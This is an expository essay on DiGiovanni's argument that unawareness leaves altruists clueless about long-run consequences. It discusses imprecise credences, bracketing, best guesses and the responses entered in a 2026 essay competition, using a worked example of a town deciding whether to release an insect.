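The unawareness-inclusive expected value of A is the collection of EV_p(A) values for every distribution p in the set. Option A is better than option B only if EV_p(A) is higher than EV_p(B) under every one of these distributions. If neither option is better, and their expected values aren't equal under every distribution, they are incomparable. DiGiovanni describes the model as the least bad way to formalise a vague state of mind.

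The person compares the options under one distribution at a time, so two options can be comparable even if their ranges of value overlap. Suppose release is worth 0 under one distribution and 100 under another, while the cage is worth −5 and 95 respectively. Release is better because it is worth 5 more under each distribution.

Suppose a new harvest forecast doubles the advantage of release if the insect controls the pest, from 10 units to 20. The conceived possibilities now contribute 0.5 × 20 = 10 to the comparison. The catch-all has a probability of 0.2 under either option, so the total is 10 + 0.2d, where d is the average advantage of release if the catch-all is true. The verdict depends on which values of d the town's distributions allow.

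| Range of d | Range of EV(A) − EV(B) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| −80 to +60 | −6 to +22 | Incomparable |
| −40 to +60 | +2 to +22 | Release |
| −80 to −60 | −6 to −2 | Keep caged |

Release wins whenever the lower bound of d is above −50. A councillor might propose that the town act on the middle of the range, which is +8 in the first row. DiGiovanni rejects such averages because they bring back the precision that the range was meant to avoid.

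The rule can have odd results when there are more than two options. Suppose the town could also keep the insect caged and buy netting, which would save 1 unit of harvest and have no unforeseen effects. Netting is certainly better than the cage alone. But in the first row of the table, release is between 7 units worse and 21 units better than netting, so those two are incomparable. DiGiovanni concludes that a person may have no reason to choose an option that certainly does some good over one that may do harm.

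### The unawareness argument

This rule models the state of mind that DiGiovanni thinks altruists are in, although his argument doesn't depend on this model. The argument is about people who want to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. In DiGiovanni's term, such a person "c-prefers" A to B if she prefers A because of an impartial comparison of the possible consequences. The argument has three premises.

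1. To justify c-preferring A to B, she must in some sense expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would assign A the higher expected value.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no argument for expecting her idealised self to rank A higher, lower or level. She should not represent the options with precise expected values, and she should not always force herself to make a best guess.
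3. Because of unawareness, her understanding of the consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

Therefore, nobody is justified in c-preferring any action to any other. The idealised self has the same evidence as the real person but reasons far better. DiGiovanni deliberately leaves "expect" vague to cover rough, informal weighing as well as calculation.

He thinks other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide a person who has no idea which of her options is better for the universe as a whole, so he does not conclude that nothing matters. He is also unmoved by the reply that we always have to choose something, since those values can guide the choice and having to choose doesn't give anyone an impartial reason to choose A.

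Another objection is that people who treat options as incomparable can lose out in a series of trades. Someone with a ticket for release might swap it for a ticket for the cage, since she prefers neither. She might then swap that for a ticket for release with 1 unit taken off, for the same reason, and end up worse off than when she started. DiGiovanni answers that this objection relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that a person must make each choice without regard to the choices that led up to it. He finds this principle much less plausible than his first premise. The ticket holder could avoid the loss by remembering what she had given up.

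### Sandwiches and the far future

Unawareness affects small decisions too. Someone about to eat a sandwich may not have thought of a hypothesis on which it will kill her. DiGiovanni argues that she can eat it anyway, because she understands the physical mechanisms well and people have a long record of eating sandwiches safely. He thinks a comparison becomes arbitrary only when its result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details of a coarse model. With a sandwich, any reasonable way of filling them in gives the same result. He thinks altruists who care about the whole future lack both this kind of understanding and a comparable record.

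Dickens objects that people can't measure their unawareness from inside their own models, because those models leave out the mechanisms they are unaware of. He is more uncertain about the far future than about a sandwich, and he can think of more considerations that might reverse his view of it. But he has already thought of all those considerations, so they don't show that he has missed more about the far future. He knows of no clear justification for saying that the chance of a sandwich having some outcome he has never considered is below 5%. His experience with other sandwiches doesn't settle the question, since he has never eaten this one. If he can assume the chance is small without clear justification when he chooses lunch, he thinks he can do the same for the far future.

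He is right about mechanisms, but a track record can limit the probability of what lies outside a model. Suppose people have eaten 10,000 similar sandwiches and none of them died. The formula that gave the town a 25% chance of another negative consideration puts the chance that the next sandwich is deadly at 1/10,002. That figure covers every way a sandwich can kill, including ways nobody has conceived. It assumes that this sandwich resembles the others, but Dickens accepts induction too. He holds that the inductive evidence about the far future is weaker but still worth something. DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree, and thinks the degree is what matters.

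The exemption depends on the person's goal as well as the act. Buying lunch holds up a queue and so may change who is born. Someone who just wants lunch can ignore that effect. But if she wants what is best for all beings everywhere, DiGiovanni thinks she is at present probably clueless about which of any two actions is better, and that would include buying one sandwich or another. The town is closer to the person who just wants lunch, because it cares about its own district and may have a record of earlier releases.

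Since the difference is one of degree, a best guess must at some point stop being good enough. Jim Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that it is unclear where that point is. DiGiovanni recognises a version of the problem but is confident that altruists are past the point. Buhler resists the most radical form of this claim, which allows no exceptions, and thinks there are at least some in contrived situations.

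Greaves and MacAskill doubt that altruists are past that point. They accept, for the sake of argument, that a person may need a set of distributions, but deny that any plausible amount of imprecision would undermine the case for focusing on the far future. They think that on every distribution in a reasonable set, spending to reduce the risks from AI saves more than one life per $100,000. DiGiovanni replies that this understates how easily such work could backfire.

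The disagreement is about the bottom of the range. DiGiovanni needs a distribution on which the spending does harm, because spending that did very little good would still be better than nothing. In terms of the town example, Greaves and MacAskill claim that the lower bound of d is well above −50, in which case the width of the range would not matter.

### Best guesses

According to DiGiovanni, people who reject his conclusion should say which premise they reject, because their answer affects what they ought to do. For example, if they think best guesses are legitimate, they should base those guesses on every consideration they can find, including outlandish ones. If they think they may set aside the effects they are clueless about, they should arguably work on nearer problems.

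Dickens defends best guesses on the grounds that a person can have good reasons without being able to say what they are. Mathematicians, for instance, often judge correctly that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it. He also sees no sharp difference between predicting dice, elections and the far future. Political forecasters face possibilities they haven't thought of, yet they give precise probabilities and do better than chance.

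DiGiovanni answers that when someone can't tell how to weigh conflicting evidence, her intuitive guess is one more piece of evidence to weigh, not a tiebreaker. The comparison with mathematics is also weak because mathematicians often find out later whether a hunch was right, so a good record can earn them some trust, but nobody has such a record for hunches about the total effects of an action. In the town, one councillor's best guess for d might be −10, which puts release ahead by 8 units, and another's might be −55, which puts it behind by 1. If neither can explain her figure, each can still use the rule to decide how to vote, but the town can't use it to choose between their guesses.

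A practical defence of best guesses is that people who use precise numbers make better decisions. DiGiovanni thinks this begs the question. To say that one method does better on average, a person has to decide how much weight to give each kind of decision. If she uses precise weights, she has assumed the kind of precision she was trying to defend.

### Setting aside what one is clueless about

Jesse Clifton and colleagues have proposed a rule called bracketing for choosing between two options, A and B. A person looks for groups of beneficiaries for whom she can say which option has the higher expected total value. She keeps only the groups to which she can't add anyone else without becoming clueless. If A is better than B for every group she keeps, she should choose A.

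Suppose release brings the growers 10 units under every distribution, and its effect on everyone else, taken as one group, ranges from −16 to +12. The total then ranges from −6 to +22, as in the table. The town is clueless about everyone except the growers, so bracketing favours release. Its rationale is that cluelessness about the effects on some people shouldn't override the reasons provided by the effects on others. Bracketing doesn't require the town to claim that unforeseen effects cancel out, or to take any other view on the expected effect on everyone else.

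Bracketing can also fail to give an answer. Suppose the growers would gain between 5 and 15 units and the birds that eat the pest would lose between 5 and 15, with no link between the two. The total then runs from −10 to +10, so the two groups together favour neither option. The growers therefore form one largest group, which favours release, and the birds form another, which favours the cage. Clifton thinks something like this may apply to campaigns against eating meat, which help farmed animals but might harm wild ones.

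The answer also depends on what counts as a beneficiary. Persons are the most natural choice, but Clifton suspects that bracketing would then give little guidance. It would probably give more if the beneficiaries were regions of space and time, but he admits that such regions have no moral importance of their own. DiGiovanni raises a related objection. A donor might say that her donation will certainly save lives now, and that she is clueless about its other effects. She could equally say that it certainly makes one particular happy future less likely, and that she is clueless about its other effects, including the lives saved now. Unless there is a reason to divide the effects in one particular way, bracketing can support either choice. DiGiovanni also still cares about the effects that bracketing sets aside.

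A variant called bottom-up bracketing counts only the verdicts of individuals. Suppose that if the town chose release, Ann would lose 1 unit, and either Bea or Carl would gain 20 units while the other lost 5, but the town has no idea which. Together the three would gain 14 units for certain, so ordinary bracketing favours release. Bottom-up bracketing favours the cage, because Ann is the only one for whom the town can tell which option is better. A defender would say that only individuals, not aggregates of people, can have a complaint against the town. That is a coherent view of morality, but it would require the town to give up a guaranteed total gain of 14 to spare Ann a loss of 1.

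### Weighing only identified reasons

DiGiovanni describes reasons-based choice as a relatively promising framework for people who can't calculate expected values, and some entrants in the essay competition of August 2026 tried to develop it. In one version, a person who finds a reason for option A looks for a comparably weighty reason for option B, and prefers A if she finds none. She never adds up all the consequences. Similarly, we expect the sun to rise tomorrow because we know of a mechanism that makes it rise and of nothing that would stop it, even though we haven't surveyed every unknown way it might fail to.

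If the town followed this method, it would compare the considerations on its list and leave out the catch-all. But the fact that the breeder drew up the list is also an identified reason, even though it concerns unidentified possibilities, so the town would be ignoring evidence if it didn't count it. If it does, it must also count the insurer's month of searching for harms, and it is again weighing conflicting reasons about the catch-all. So the method is most useful where there are no such general reasons, or where they all favor the same option.

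DiGiovanni's own reply is similar. He says that a justified preference has to reflect the balance of all the reasons a person has, and that finding some reasons on one side is not enough.

### Ignoring unawareness

A more pragmatic response is that if the unawareness argument is right, no choice is better than any other, so we lose nothing by assuming it is wrong. DiGiovanni answers that if the argument is right, the options are incomparable rather than equal. Suppose the town has a credence of 0.1 that the argument is wrong, in which case release leads by 10 units. If the options were equal when the argument is right, release would lead by 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit overall. But if the lead is anywhere from −6 to +22 when the argument is right, the overall lead runs from −4.4 to +20.8, and the town still can't say which option is better.

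Toby Crisford, whose essay reached the judges' shortlist, offers a more developed version. He suggests adopting the assumption that the difference in total value between any two actions is usually small, no larger than the range of welfare that one person might experience. Weak evidence for an enormous effect then hardly changes the estimate. Suppose a person's prior for an effect is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A new estimate e, with a typical error of s, moves her expectation to

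e / (1 + s²).

If a speculative argument gives an estimated effect of 1,000, with a typical error of 1,000, her expectation moves to about 0.001. If a careful trial gives an estimated effect of 1, with a typical error of 0.1, her expectation moves to about 0.99. She can therefore concentrate on well-measured effects without completely ignoring the others.

Crisford defends the assumption on pragmatic grounds. He compares it to the assumption that the world has simple patterns, without which no one could learn anything from experience. But traffic delays, and other small causes that change who is born, are evidence against his assumption. He could apply it only to effects people can foresee, but then it wouldn't cover the catch-all.

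### The 2026 competition

The main debate over DiGiovanni's argument ran from 17 to 23 August (EA Forum, *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, 2026). *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the competition drew 76 essays. Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni judged them. Elliott Thornley won the first prize of $2,500, and Magnus Vinding, writing as "unsharp", shared second place with a defender of bottom-up bracketing. The judges did not award a further prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds.

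Thornley's argument starts with a proposition X about which you are so clueless that your distributions give it every probability from below 0.01 to above 0.99. You can save 100 lives if X is true, save 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for certain. Under some distributions, X has a probability below 0.01, so the first bet saves less than one life on average. Under others, X has a probability above 0.99, so the second bet saves less than one life on average. DiGiovanni's first premise therefore gives you no justification for preferring either bet to saving one life for certain. Yet under every distribution, at least one of the bets is far better than saving one life, and Thornley thinks it would be wrong to choose the one life.

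He then adds a fair coin. If you take the first bet on heads and the second on tails, you save 50 lives on average under every distribution, because the two bets average out whatever the probability of X is. The coin toss is therefore better than the certain life by DiGiovanni's own rule. Thornley generalises this. Under standard assumptions, if an option isn't the best under any distribution, some random mixture of the other options is better than it under every distribution. So if any such options exist in real life, we are justified in preferring something to them, and DiGiovanni's conclusion is false.

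Thornley's example was a $5 donation to a charity that grants the wishes of sick children. He argued that no amount of reflection could show $5 to be better than both $4.99 and $5.01, so it could not be the best option. A commenter pointed out that $5 might still be no worse than either, since all three could be equally good. Thornley agreed that the test fails. A person would have to ask directly whether reflection could ever show the $5 donation to be best or tied for best, which he admitted is much harder to judge.

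He advises choosing an option that is uniquely the best under at least one distribution, such as the one you would give if forced to name numbers. As he observes, this leads almost back to acting on a best guess. In an assessment published by Aldred and Tremlett, Clifton calls the argument "really neat" but finds this kind of support very weak. An option can be the best under one distribution and terrible under another, so he is reluctant to let such support override other moral views. He also doubts that a person must prefer the coin toss, since she knows that once the coin has landed she will no longer prefer the bet it picked to the certain life. But denying that she should prefer the toss means giving up the rule that an option is better if it has the higher expected value under every distribution.

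Vinding objects that the verdict under that rule can change too abruptly. If 999 distributions favour release and one favours the cage, the options are incomparable, but if the last distribution also favours release, release is simply better. Vinding would measure how strongly the distributions favour an option. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Suppose the cage is worth exactly 0 and release is worth between −6 and +22. The range for release has a midpoint of 8 and a half-width of 14, so the score is 8/14, or about 0.57. If the top of the range stays at +22 and the bottom rises from −1 to +1, the score rises only from about 0.91 to 1.10, whereas DiGiovanni's verdict changes from incomparable to release being better. Vinding recommends acting on the options that score best, which he thinks may include research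 and saving flexible resources.

Mogensen thought Vinding's concerns about the rule were important but wasn't sure how to understand the alternative. Whether a person should prefer A to B seems to be a yes-or-no question, and it isn't obvious what an answer of 0.57 would mean. Clifton objected that the formula violates independence, roughly the principle that whatever two options have in common should not affect how they compare. In the earlier case, for example, where release was worth 0 or 100 and the cage −5 or 95, release is better by 5 under both distributions. But its score is only 5/100, because uncertainty that affects both options equally has widened both ranges.

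Clifton's main worry was that the edges of the set are too vague to use in the formula. The town's score depends entirely on the lowest and highest values of d, which are the figures the town is least able to defend. With −80 as the lowest value, the score is 0.57. With −120, it falls to about 0.22, and with −200 it is negative, so the formula favours the cage. A councillor who can't say whether d might be as low as −200 can't use the score to say that either option is even slightly better.
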